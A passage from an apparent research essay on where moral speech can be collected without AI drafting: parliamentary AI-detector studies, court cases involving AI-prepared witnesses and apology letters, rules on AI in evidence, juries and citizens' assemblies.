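The rise from one year to the next is more reliable, since false positives could produce it only if their rate climbed quickly. The gap between the chambers is harder to interpret, because House members give many short set-piece speeches about local people and events, and the detector may wrongly flag such formulaic human text more often. The gap between the parties is hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2026 the detector flagged 19.3% of turns by House Republicans and 10.8% of turns by House Democrats, and we would need a baseline for each party to tell how much of that comes from AI.

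Flags were also unevenly spread among members. Of the 270 members with at least 10 eligible turns in 2026, 80 had no flagged turns and 25 had more than 40% of their turns flagged. Repeated flags may reflect only a member's style, which is a reason against dropping those 25 members.

### The social leaning of AI-written text

Decker also asked whether the AI-written texts differed politically. He had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rate each text on five scales, including economic ideology, social ideology and partisanship. Within both parties, AI-written texts were rated more socially progressive than other texts, even after he controlled for the member's own ideology. The difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties.

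If chatbots shift members' stated values by that much, a study of moral change in Congress since 2022 would measure the chatbots' values as well as the members'. Decker doubts that chatbots have so large an effect. He is "fairly confident" that the result reflects the house style of the AI companies' models, together with unobserved selection in which resolutions and extensions staff give to AI. Selection could explain much of the result, because a note congratulating a community centre on its anniversary will probably read as more progressive than a speech about the border, whoever drafts it, and staff are likelier to use a chatbot for the note. He found a similar but smaller difference in bills, which seemed to come from resolutions, with no sign of it in substantive legislation.

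A language model also did the rating, and AI phrasing itself may have affected its scores, regardless of content. One check would be to have people rate AI-written and human-written tributes by the same member and compare the results.

He also found that the AI-written speeches were wordier, used "we" more than "I", and referred less to particular bills or other specifics. For moral data, the lack of specifics may be the greater loss, because speakers usually reveal their reasons when they discuss a specific case.

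### What congressional staff say

People who prepare speeches can describe how AI text gets into them, which detectors can't show. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members, some anonymously, for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Both chambers permit chatbots for official work, and staff use them for speeches, press releases, amendments and hearing questions. Most said they didn't know the rules, and one former senior Republican staffer described his office as "a free-for-all".

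Congressional offices differ in how they use AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use it to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches, and her office holds unannounced checks. Sydney Broome, press secretary to a Louisiana congressman, uses Claude to look up reporters' names but won't use it for anything in her boss's name. A Democratic staffer said his office was exploring how to give AI the member's past statements so that it could write in the member's voice. Epoch AI's test with imitations of known authors suggests that this would make AI text harder to detect.

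Staff also said that Copilot, the Microsoft assistant for which the House bought 6,000 licences, refuses to criticise a party or a politician, though aides can use it to write praise. Other chatbots are available, so this restriction doesn't show which speeches are drafted with AI, but it is one reason to expect more AI use in tributes than in accusations.

These interviews show that staff draft speeches with AI, but they can't show how many do, and people have a reason to keep quiet about it. Polling for The Economist found that British voters disapproved of AI in politicians' speeches more than in any other political writing. When the magazine approached the heaviest users in Parliament, the most common response was surprise and denial.

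### Two analyses with a baseline

*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) compares speech in the Welsh Parliament, the Senedd, from before and after ChatGPT, a comparison that is missing for Congress. It pairs 300 later extracts with 300 earlier ones of similar length and from a similar kind of business. Pangram flagged 43 of the later extracts (14.3%) as fully or partly AI-generated and none of the earlier ones. Its false positive rate is therefore probably below 1%, and nearly all of the 43 flags are likely to be correct. The share flagged was 1% for 2024–25, 15% for early 2026, and 27% after that year's election.

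An election also changes who is speaking, so the last step may not mean that the same people changed their habits. Allen could test only contributions in English, because Pangram doesn't handle Welsh, and he notes that his samples don't represent all Senedd debate. He proposes that every member publish a statement of how their office uses AI. These statements would be as useful to collectors as to voters.

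In a larger analysis, The Economist estimates that AI drafts one in ten words in UK parliamentary debates, up from near zero in 2024. It reports that Pangram flagged almost no speeches from before November 2022. More than half of MPs barely use AI for speeches. Those who do use it tend to use it heavily, and many of them first won their seats in 2024. Pangram rarely flagged speeches by ministers and party leaders, who have speechwriters.

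The Economist found that as much as 20% of what Canadian members of parliament said in late 2025 was AI-generated, according to CityNews. The Economist also puts the rate for Canadian and Australian speeches at triple the British rate, which is inconsistent with figures of 20% for Canada and 10% for Britain. It may be comparing flagged speeches in one place and flagged words in the other, or different months.

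Dale Smith, a journalist who covers the Canadian Parliament, found the 20% surprisingly high. Smith (2026) points out in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that members recite talking points from their leaders' offices, and that backbenchers can get speeches on certain bills from civil servants. A detector might mistake such rote material for AI writing. But members recited scripts before 2022 too, and Pangram flagged hardly any parliamentary speech from then, which largely answers this concern. The answer would be complete if The Economist had given the pre-ChatGPT rate for each country separately.

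Smith's other point is more awkward for collectors, because a speech written by a civil servant in 2015 wasn't in the member's own words either. Using older or AI-free speeches therefore excludes chatbot drafting but not ghostwriting. Smith would like the Canadian Commons to return to a 1956 Speaker's ruling that limited the use of prepared speeches. Doing so would improve moral data more than any AI detector would.

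In June 2026 the Labour MP Steve Yemm asked the House what he called a fundamental question about technology and society: "Who is shaping whom?" Someone collecting moral views on AI would have picked out that passage at once, but Pangram flagged the speech as entirely AI-written. Yemm told The Economist that his office uses AI tools for many tasks, including speeches.

### Drafting notes read aloud in New Brunswick

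On 9 June 2026, in a speech criticising a bill to create an advocate for energy consumers, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature, read out a sentence offering "a more natural, flowing version of that section". He made two similar slips in the speech. Nobody in the chamber seems to have reacted at the time. Global News' *Video of New Brunswick politician’s apparent AI use goes viral* reported that the clip went viral weeks later.

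In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Viral Canadian Politician Who Read AI Slop in Speech Apologises*, Oliver then admitted that he had failed to remove AI prompts when he printed the final version. He added, "The sentiment of my speech was certainly mine." That may well be true, but he also told the chamber that "our duty is to look beyond the press release", and nobody can now tell whether he or a chatbot chose the word "duty".

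The video is the best evidence in this case because an edited official report might have omitted the stray lines. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026) gives the location of the 34-minute speech in the Assembly's official recording.

The speech is also a rare test of a detector on AI-drafted text that somebody delivered. Gillham's *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern* (2026) divided a transcript into 24 blocks, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The other five are either misses or passages that a person wrote, so the result doesn't establish the detector's sensitivity, but it suggests that the detector still works on text read aloud.

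Gillham then tested the legislature's published transcripts from March 2022 to May 2026, again using only English turns of more than 100 words. In the last 12 months, the detector flagged 499 of 2,181 turns, or 22.9%. Oliver was about average, with nine of his 34 turns flagged. The rate rose with length and exceeded 50% for turns of more than 1,000 words. Long turns are more often prepared, which would explain the rise, but detectors also catch more AI text in longer passages.

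The detector flagged 59.3% of turns under the official heading for condolences and congratulations, compared with 25.3% for statements by members and 21.5% for statements by ministers. Some of that difference may be false positives, because people have always written condolences to a formula. Only testing the detector on condolences from before ChatGPT would show how many. But Decker found the same pattern with another detector, in the extensions where members of Congress put their congratulations.

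Politicians' tributes to people who have died or retired are full of moral expression, because they describe what made the person good. In August 2026, for instance, a tribute in the Congressional Record (2026) praised an Alabama sheriff for his "integrity, devotion, and kindness". There is no sign that AI drafted it, but a researcher studying which virtues politicians admire would look first at passages like this one, and they come from the part of the record where AI drafting seems to be most common.

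Leaving out tributes would also skew the collection, because it would remove most of the praise but keep the accusations from ordinary debate. Politicians would then seem quicker to blame others than they are. It is better to take praise from unscripted exchanges where possible, or to use tributes from before November 2022 and say so.

### Counting "I rise to speak"

Some British politicians think the phrase "I rise to speak" is a sign that ChatGPT helped write a speech. Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that he and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo" during debates, listening for "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome searched Hansard and found 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in both Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same period of 2024 and 227 in the same period of 2023.

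2023 is a better baseline than 2024, because Parliament dissolved at the end of May 2024 for the general election and the new one didn't meet until July, so there were fewer debates and fewer openings. Measured against 2023, the rise is 2.6-fold rather than 4.6-fold.

The election also brought in 335 new MPs, about half of the Commons. If the MPs who stayed on used the phrase as often in 2025 as in 2023, and those who left had never used it, the new MPs would account for the other 374 uses, or a little over one each in eight months. They could easily have reached that rate without a chatbot, by picking up a formal opening from a guide or from each other. There were also far more Labour backbenchers with government bills to support.

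The count alone is therefore weak evidence of AI drafting. The new intake can't be treated as an explanation that rules out AI, however, since The Economist found many of the heaviest AI users in it. To separate the effect of AI from that of new members, a researcher could count the phrase per sitting day among members who served both before and after 2022, and check whether its use jumped after earlier elections with many new members, such as those of 1997 and 2010. A rise among the long-serving members, with no jump after 1997 or 2010, would be much better evidence of AI drafting.

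The phrase "I rise to speak" is less useful now because members know about it, and a search of Hansard will also count the times they say it in mockery. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat said it three times in a row to mock Labour members for using it, according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*.

Written questions raise the same problem. They doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). But 2024 was the shortened year for these figures too, and Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters podcast e138* suggested ambitious new MPs as another possible cause.

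### What to keep from a conscience vote

Party managers tell members how to vote on most bills, but on a conscience vote, or free vote, they leave the decision to each member, so the arguments are more likely to be the member's own. The UK's assisted dying bill is a good example. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, proposed to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives if they had less than six months to live. The Commons approved the principle on 29 November 2024 by 330 votes to 275, and passed the bill on 20 June 2025 by 314 to 291.

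The November debate is the safer source. By The Economist's estimate, almost no speech in Parliament was AI-drafted in 2024, but the share was growing by the following summer. A collector could reasonably keep and label even the prepared speeches from November, and be stricter about those from June.

The passages to keep first are those in which members answer each other. While Danny Kruger, a Conservative opponent of the assisted dying bill, was speaking, the Labour member Cat Eccles objected on a point of order to his use of the word "suicide", which she found offensive. Kruger replied that the word was accurate because the bill would amend the Suicide Act. They disagreed about whether an accurate word can still wrong the people it describes. Each was reacting to what the other had just said, so neither is likely to have used a draft.

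Leadbeater's prepared opening speech described what dying people and their families had gone through. It is essential to a study of the reasons on each side, but a strict collector studying wording would leave out the prepared text and keep her replies to members who interrupted.

Personal testimony falls in between. Meg Hillier, a Labour member who opposed the bill, told the House about her daughter's time in hospital with a painful illness and how good medicine had eased the pain. A chatbot could still have drafted this account of her own experience. The video would help because it shows how much of a speech is read aloud from a text.

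When a member reads out a constituent's letter, the words come from someone outside the chamber, who in 2025 may have written them with a chatbot's help. A collector who keeps the letter should record it separately, as writing by an unknown author.

This selection favours short passages, which detectors handle badly and which studies with a 100-word minimum mostly skipped. How safe they are to include depends on how they were produced, which a collector can check by reading the previous turn. A reply that takes up the previous speaker's word or example is probably unscripted. An intervention that would make equal sense anywhere in the debate may well have been read from a prepared text.

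Ordinary debates contain such exchanges too. In a Senate argument about voter ID, reproduced in Capitol Releases' *Floor speeches*, a senator insists several times that he does not have to yield the floor, and objects that the talk about voter ID is "an accusation". His speech is repetitive and barely grammatical, which suggests that AI did little or none of the drafting.

### Whose morality a parliament records

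A collection made this way would be fairly well insulated from AI drafting, but its speakers would all be politicians. The average MP elected in 2024 was about 50, and about nine in ten had been to university, compared with roughly a third of adults in England and Wales. Few came to Parliament from manual or routine jobs. Members of the House of Lords are even less representative of the population, with an average age of around 70. The record has many more former barristers than former hospital cleaners, and the two groups might well argue differently about what carers are owed.

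Weighting can't fully correct this. A researcher can count the few members from working-class backgrounds more heavily, but those members have all gone through party selection, won an election and spent years in politics.

Party discipline further narrows the range of views expressed in debates. Outside conscience votes, members who disagree with the party line have good reason to say nothing, and transcripts do not record unspoken disagreement. *Speech as data for the politics and partisanship of legislators* describes methods that turn millions of parliamentary statements into data on members' partisan loyalties and political positions. However, a speech that shows party loyalty is doubtful evidence of what the member thinks is right.

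Members are also talking to voters. *Social media has made parliamentary debates dumber and more boring* (Savage, 2026) quotes figures from The Economist on the length of speeches in the British Parliament. The average was almost 1,000 words in 1938 and still almost 900 until 1970. It then fell to 460 in 2024, with the sharpest decline after Twitter added video in 2015. The timing doesn't prove that social media caused the decline, but a member who wants a clip to share has a reason to state a verdict and leave out the doubts, which are often more interesting. Conscience votes reduce the pressure of party discipline but don't remove this incentive, because voters are watching then too.

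Oral evidence to committees is a partial remedy. Witnesses from outside politics have to answer questions aloud and at some length, and members can press them when an answer is vague. The committee on the assisted dying bill heard more than 50 witnesses in January 2025. Most were doctors, lawyers and other specialists, but a few were bereaved relatives, who could say what they thought their family had been owed.

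In Congress, witnesses usually submit a written statement and read out a short version of it, so their answers to questions are the part to keep. AI may have helped write the questions, though. An aide told The Washington Post that his subcommittee had used AI to help generate the questions for a hearing. The subcommittee had also used AI to suggest the witnesses. The answers are still the witness's own, but AI-generated questions help determine which moral issues come up.

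Politicians choose which witnesses committees hear, and they mostly invite experts and organisations. Opponents of the assisted dying bill complained that its supporters outnumbered them on the witness list. Committee evidence adds the views of people who aren't politicians, but it can't show how common those views are.

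## Courtroom proceedings

Criminal courts hear from people whom no party would select and no committee would invite, usually about blame. Moral speech occurs at nearly every stage of a case, from a suspect's first excuse to the judge's reasons for the sentence. Two recent English cases show that answers to questions are not always better protected from AI drafting than documents are, although that is a reasonable first assumption.

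### From the police interview to the witness box

A suspect who tells detectives "he owed me money and he laughed at me" is justifying himself, probably in his own words. Police in England record these interviews, and an arrested suspect has no phone to hand and doesn't know what the police will ask. The main exception is the prepared statement, which a chatbot could have helped write and which a solicitor may read out before the suspect declines to answer anything else. Complainants are freer to prepare, and some will have described the events to a chatbot before speaking to an officer. Police interviews therefore protect against AI drafting much better than against AI influence.

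Written witness statements were a poor source for a witness's own wording even before ChatGPT, because an officer or solicitor typically composes them from the witness's answers and the witness signs them. Witnesses usually reread their statements before testifying, so their testimony can include the drafter's phrases.

In court, witnesses first answer open questions from their own side and are then cross-examined by the other. Cross-examination forces people to defend what they did, but the lawyer supplies much of the moral vocabulary. If the lawyer asks "You abandoned her, didn't you?" and the witness answers "No", the accusation is in the lawyer's words and the witness has added only one. The longer answers, in which the witness explains or objects, are the ones worth keeping.

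### A complainant prepared by AI

A rape trial at Lewes Crown Court stopped midway because of how the complainant had prepared for cross-examination, as Lady Justice May recounts in the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026). After the defence challenged the complainant about where they were at one point in the evening, the complainant searched their cloud storage at home and brought screenshots to court. The trial judge then ordered a full download of their phone. It held two documents, which summarised the complainant's memories of the night and set out 24 likely questions with suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity". The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare. The defence never accepted that AI had written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the assumption that it had.

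The trial judge ruled that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and that a fair trial had become impossible. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and sent the case for retrial. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded, as far as the judges knew, some years before the trial and long before any use of AI. Only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt, and a jury could compare those with the documents.

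A collector could follow the same reasoning and keep the interview but set aside the cross-examination, even though live answers to a hostile questioner are usually among the safest material. The method worked because lawyers' questions in such cases are fairly predictable, and the judges called the 24 questions "highly pertinent". The transcript might not show whether a witness had memorised the suggested answers, and so delivered an AI draft, or had read them once and answered in their own words, which would be only AI influence. In *R v Momodou*, an earlier case that May quotes, the court warned that even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their evidence after training, perhaps without realising it.

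The Court of Appeal saw one advantage in an AI coach over a person who coaches a witness in private, because the AI leaves a complete record. In this case the record was complete only for the chatbot's side of the conversation. The judges did not know what the complainant had typed, so nobody could tell which of the suggested words were originally the complainant's. The documents also came to light only through a dispute about screenshots. Police don't routinely search complainants' phones, so a collector who finds no sign of AI coaching in another trial has only weak evidence that there was none.

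### Answers through smart glasses

Witnesses can also get help while they are answering. The best-documented example is *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), a High Court civil trial in London in January 2026 about who owned a property company. Laimonas Jakstys, one of the claimants, gave evidence through an interpreter and kept pausing before he replied. The opposing barrister and the interpreter heard interference from around him. He was wearing smart glasses, and Judge Agnello told him to take them off. A few questions later, a voice came from the phone in his jacket.

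Jakstys's call log showed repeated calls that day to a contact named "abra kadabra", the last one three minutes before he entered the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver and he thought the voice had been ChatGPT. The judge believed neither explanation. She found that somebody had been feeding him answers through the glasses, and she rejected all his evidence. The other side alleged that the coach was a lawyer following the trial by video link, but the judge did not decide who it was.

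On the court's findings, a person was coaching Jakstys, and AI was only an excuse. But a chatbot could coach a witness through the same channel. Saara Idelbi, a barrister quoted in *High Court*, a Legal Futures article about the case, points out that a language model sending text to a lens or audio to an earbud might not produce the interference that exposed Jakstys.

Pauses are a poor test for this kind of help. Interpretation slows every exchange, and Jakstys also hesitated often once the glasses were gone, which the judge put down to his no longer knowing what to say. She paid more attention to answers that didn't fit the questions. When asked about a phone call, he told a story about the gift of a cot. A collector can look for the same mismatch, which reveals some kind of script but not where it came from. Another witness also answered in what the judge called mini speeches, but she made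 no finding that he had worn a device.

### Apologies and character letters

After a conviction, people submit more documents, and these are more openly moral. Defendants apologise, friends and employers vouch for them, and victims describe the harm. They write most of these documents at home, with as much help as they like.

LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026), a legal trade press article, describes a sentencing in Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2026. A woman who had pleaded guilty to arson, burglary and other offences gave the court two letters of apology, one for the judge and one for her victims. Judge Tom Gilbert thought them "nicely written". He asked two AI tools to draft a letter to a judge expressing remorse, and their drafts matched hers almost word for word. She then admitted that she had used AI to help.

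A near-verbatim match is much better evidence of AI drafting than a detector's flag, but the lack of a match isn't evidence that a person wrote the letter. If the defendant had told the chatbot about the fire and the people who lost their belongings in it, Gilbert couldn't have reproduced the resulting letter from a one-line request.

Her lawyer argued that people should not be blamed for using available technology. Gilbert held that using it undermined the sentiments in the letters. Their exchange is more useful to a collector than the letters because it records two people disputing aloud whether an apology drafted by AI can be sincere.

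LawFuel recommends that clients write remorse letters by hand, which it notes many lawyers already tell them to do, but anyone can copy out a chatbot's letter in ten minutes. As an alternative, LawFuel suggests that the client explain in person why the letter reflects their feelings. These explanations would be far better data, but conversations between lawyers and clients are confidential. Character letters have the same weakness as apologies, and the defendant's side also chooses who writes them.

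### A dead man's likeness in Arizona

Christopher Pelkey was killed in a road-rage shooting in 2021. When the man who shot him was sentenced in Arizona in 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him introduced itself as AI, addressed the killer and spoke of forgiveness. AI generated the voice, but Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script.

By Wales's account, she wrote the script without AI, although the face and voice that delivered it were synthetic. The video also included genuine clips of Pelkey, which a collector would have to separate from the scripted part. The moral view in the script is harder to attribute. Pelkey never spoke those words, and Wales has said that she was not ready to forgive the man herself and wrote what she believed her brother would have said. A collector should therefore file the speech as Wales's writing about her brother's values,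 not as a statement of her own.

Ordinary victim statements raise the opposite worry, that a real person may be reading text written by a chatbot. Even before chatbots, victims often had help from police officers or support workers. If a recording exists, the best parts to keep are those where the speaker departs from the written text.

### Sentencing remarks

When judges pass sentence, they explain why one act deserves more punishment than another, and few public speakers reason about blame so carefully. In serious cases, judges usually write their remarks beforehand, so the text could include AI drafting. Judges in England and Wales have official guidance on AI, last reissued in October 2025, but a researcher can't tell from it how a particular set of remarks was written.

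Reasons a judge gives on the spot are easier to trust as the judge's own words. In the transcript of the ruling that stopped the Lewes trial, the judge starts to say he is satisfied, digresses into what he has heard and read, and begins again with "I am quite satisfied", which would be an odd thing for a chatbot to produce.

Sentencing remarks are still unreliable evidence of what a judge thinks is right. Guidelines supply the categories and much of the vocabulary, such as "culpability" and "aggravating factors", and judges have to apply the law even when they think it too harsh or too lenient.

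### What the rules forbid

Courts have started to regulate AI in evidence, but their rules differ in how much of the preparation of evidence they cover. A Supreme Court of New South Wales practice note, printed in the NSW Government Gazette's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), bans using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The District Court of New South Wales' *District Court General Practice Note 2* has the same ban on generating content. The Local Court of New South Wales, which hears most of the state's criminal cases, adopted the Supreme Court's note for all its proceedings from January 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

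The ban does not cover work that is "merely preparatory" to the drafting. The Land and Environment Court's version, available as the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), also exempts software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes or translates. Each affidavit, witness statement and character reference must include a disclosure that generative AI did not generate its content. A defendant's friend could therefore ask a chatbot for a list of headings for a good character reference, write the text alone and truthfully make the disclosure.

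The ban extends to "other material tendered in evidence", which probably includes an apology letter that a defendant's lawyer hands up at sentencing, but the duty to disclose applies only to the three named kinds of document. If the Christchurch letters had been submitted to a court with these rules, they would probably have broken the ban without their author having to declare anything.

England is moving towards a broader test, though so far only for civil cases. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. It proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by rephrasing the witness's evidence. The final report, published in October, recommends that witnesses themselves declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their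 statements, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the duty would apply whether or not the party has a lawyer, except for procedural and interim statements that lawyers prepare and sign.

"Influenced" is the important addition because, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, it can cover AI's effect on which content a witness selects or how they develop it, even if the AI writes none of the text. On that reading, the friend's list of headings, which New South Wales permits, could be a problem in an English witness statement. The word covers only influence on the preparation of that one statement, so a witness whose sense of fairness had changed over a year of talking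 to a chatbot could presumably still sign.

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the working group wants witnesses to give evidence in their own words. The group's recommendations would not bind anyone unless the civil procedure rules changed. For criminal cases, the judges in the Lewes appeal said only that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI, and suggested that the police, prosecutors and the criminal rules committee consider regulating it.

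### What a declaration can show

A signed declaration doesn't prove that a statement is in the witness's own words. Jakstys's witness statements in the smart-glasses case were presented as complying with a practice direction meant to keep trial statements in the witness's own words, but the High Court found that other people had clearly prepared them.

A subtler difficulty is that honest witnesses who ask AI to improve their grammar don't always notice when it changes what they said, for example from "I was upset with him" to "I felt deeply betrayed". Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* and Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* (2026) between them describe *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a dispute between two brothers, neither of whom had a lawyer, over what should happen to a body after death. The defendant and his former wife disclosed that a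 "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT, had helped with the grammar, spelling and presentation of their statements. Both said they had written first drafts on their own, but neither gave those drafts to the court, and the judge gave the statements less weight because he could not be sure whose words they were. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* stresses how hard it was to test what the tool had done. The defendant and his former wife may have described their use of it truthfully, as they understood it.

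The Civil Justice Council's interim report observed that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses, and that people without lawyers might ignore a duty to declare whether they had used AI. A declaration is useful to a collector when it comes with a first draft or an interview recording. A declaration alone mainly helps the collector exclude documents when someone admits to using AI.

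The number of punished breaches doesn't measure compliance either, because it depends on how hard courts look for them. Gilbert checked the letters because they were well written. If judges generally do the same, they will suspect articulate defendants more than clumsy ones, and some of those they suspect will have written every word themselves.

A researcher could test whether a ban works by running one detector on New South Wales character references from three periods: before November 2022, the two years before the ban, and after the ban. They would then do the same for a place without a ban. If the flagging rate fell only in New South Wales, the ban would be a plausible cause. The comparison would require access to several hundred letters from each period, and courts don't normally publish them.

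### Who speaks, and what the court lets them say

Defendants are mostly men, and tend to be younger and poorer than the surrounding population. Few of them give their side at length. In US federal courts, only about one defendant in fifty goes to trial, and those who do may stay silent. For those who plead guilty, the moral account is often a letter, a lawyer's statement on their behalf, or a few words before sentencing. Many victims never report the crime, and prosecutors drop cases they expect to lose, so the victims who testify are disproportionately those whose story a prosecutor thought a jury would believe.

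Court records are useless for estimating how common a moral view is. They are much better for finding out what views exist, because they include people who rarely answer surveys and would not spend a weekend in a discussion group.

The law also restricts what these speakers may say. Witnesses of fact may report what they saw and did, but their opinions of it are mostly inadmissible. Judge Agnello complained, among other things, that Jakstys's statements were full of arguments and opinions, which are what a collector of moral speech wants. Witnesses therefore tend to express moral views indirectly, through the excuses they offer and the words they choose for what someone did. In England, victims may describe the harm they suffered, but the court disregards their opinion of the proper punishment. Many American states let victims ask for a particular sentence. A researcher comparing the two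 sets of statements might conclude that American victims are more punitive, but part of the difference is that English victims know the court will disregard their views on punishment.

Five witnesses in the smart-glasses trial testified wholly or partly through an interpreter. The English record of their interpreted answers is in the interpreter's wording, and only the original audio would preserve the witnesses' own words.

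Defendants can also earn a shorter sentence by apologising. In the Christchurch case the judge started from 45 months and took off 15% for the guilty plea, 20% for personal circumstances and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. He thought the apology proved little, but it still reduced the sentence by more than two months, and the defence had asked for a larger discount. A defendant who feels no remorse therefore has good reason to apologise, while one who claims to be innocent can't apologise without undermining the claim. An unscripted apology is safer evidence than a scripted one of how a person puts remorse into words, but it is hardly better evidence that they feel it.

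### Jury rooms and mock juries

Jury deliberations would provide the best moral data in a criminal court, but nobody may record them. Jurors are residents drawn largely by lot. They hear the same evidence and then argue about blame with no script, lawyer or audience, and they have to give reasons because they need each other's votes. In England they also hand in their phones before they start deliberating.

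It is a crime in England and Wales to disclose what jurors said in the jury room, or to ask them about it, with narrow exceptions. Recording a jury's deliberations is a US federal crime under a law Congress passed after University of Chicago researchers recorded juries in Kansas in the 1950s. The usual justifications are that jurors will speak frankly only in private, that the losing side would use any recording to attack the verdict, and that jurors could face reprisals. American jurors are generally free to talk after the trial, but by then they are describing the deliberations from memory and defending the side they took.

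Courts have occasionally made exceptions to the secrecy of jury deliberations. Around the turn of the century, judges in Arizona let researchers film 50 civil juries deliberating. Those recordings are too old for a collection that starts in 2022, and the researchers had to keep them confidential.

Mock juries fill part of the gap. The largest UK study, published by the Scottish Government in 2019, put 969 people into 64 juries, showed them a filmed rape or assault trial and recorded their deliberations. It too predates ChatGPT, so it could serve as a baseline, and a researcher could repeat the design today with phones left outside the room. In 2024 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed *The Jury: Murder Trial*, in which actors restaged a real murder trial in front of two juries that did not know about each other. The juries reached different verdicts. Their talk appears to be unscripted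 and is full of moral argument, but the producers chose the jurors and cut days of discussion to a few hours, probably keeping the quarrels.

Mock jurors also know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison, so they may be readier to convict, or less careful, than in a real case. Anyone who collects mock-jury transcripts now also has to check that the jurors were human. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school staged a mock trial with a jury of three chatbots.

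## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberative groups

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen partly by lottery to learn about, discuss and make recommendations on a public question. It resembles a jury, except that the law doesn't require its discussions to be secret. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies worldwide in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. These groups are attractive to a collector of moral speech because residents spend hours giving each other reasons, mostly without notes. But AI can help write the documents used in the discussions and produced from them, and most people who are invited never attend.

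### From the invitation to the vote

England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying met over eight weeks from April to June 2024. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?*, letters went to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Any adult at those addresses could register by answering questions about their background and attitudes. A computer then drew 34 names in a lottery designed to make the group resemble England's population. At this stage AI could at most have helped someone write the letter, since the lottery program is not a language model.

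The jurors were then briefed in a webinar, four online sessions and two in-person sessions, which took about 24 hours in total according to Independent Nurse. They heard from experts, advocates on both sides and people with personal experience (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England*). Assemblies have begun to use AI at this stage. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners are experimenting with it for translation, summaries and learning materials.

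In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray tested ChatGPT by having it write briefings on assisted dying, which no assembly used. She found that the briefings summarised the ethical and legal questions well but contained no case studies or personal testimony, and that ChatGPT often invented sources. One of her examples is mistaken, because the UK government did publish a Net Zero Strategy, in 2021. For collecting moral speech, the missing testimony is probably the bigger problem, because people tend to answer a story with stories of their own. Chwalisz and colleagues count the testimony of people affected by abortion law among the most consequential moments of Ireland's assembly on abortion.

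Members then talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator. Most of this speech is unscripted because they are responding to what somebody has just said, so it is the part of an assembly to collect first. AI is less likely to shape what members say in person than online. Four of the English jury's six main sessions were online, where a juror could have had a chatbot open beside the video call without anyone noticing.

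Towards the end, members turn their discussion into recommendations. AI drafting is most likely at this stage, because condensing days of talk is slow and a language model does it in seconds. Counting the final votes doesn't require AI, but members may be voting on wording that AI helped to write.

### Chatbots at the table

In the best-documented cases, researchers deliberately introduced a chatbot. For *Questionable devices*, Waller, Moats and colleagues took ChatGPT to eight groups discussing ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The groups had about eight people each and met in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast. Near the start of the day, each group agreed on one question for the chatbot. At the end, they read a printout of its answer and discussed it.

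Most participants treated the AI's answers as plain information. One was recorded saying that the AI printout had made them "a lot more positive" about carbon removal, after hours with expert materials that had seemed "wishy-washy".

An AI answer can also provoke moral speech that is clearly the speaker's own. One group asked how low-income families could help to remove carbon, and ChatGPT's suggestions included investing in an electric vehicle and joining local environmental groups. A participant objected that somebody trying to get a cleaning job wouldn't have time for that. A collector could safely keep such an objection, along with the printout, but the data from these workshops are confidential.

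A chatbot had a larger part in a field experiment in Kirklees, in the north of England. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) compared two groups of residents that each spent a morning developing local climate proposals. The first group, of 14 people, had no AI. A week later, a group of 15 could question an AI assistant loaded with scientific reports and local policy documents. Facilitators typed in the questions and read the answers aloud.

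The group with AI wrote 18 proposals and the other group wrote 24, because consulting the assistant slowed the discussion. But three assessors who didn't know which group wrote which proposals scored the AI group's about 37% higher on average. Some of the gain may have had nothing to do with AI, because there was only one group in each condition and the facilitators had already run the session once.

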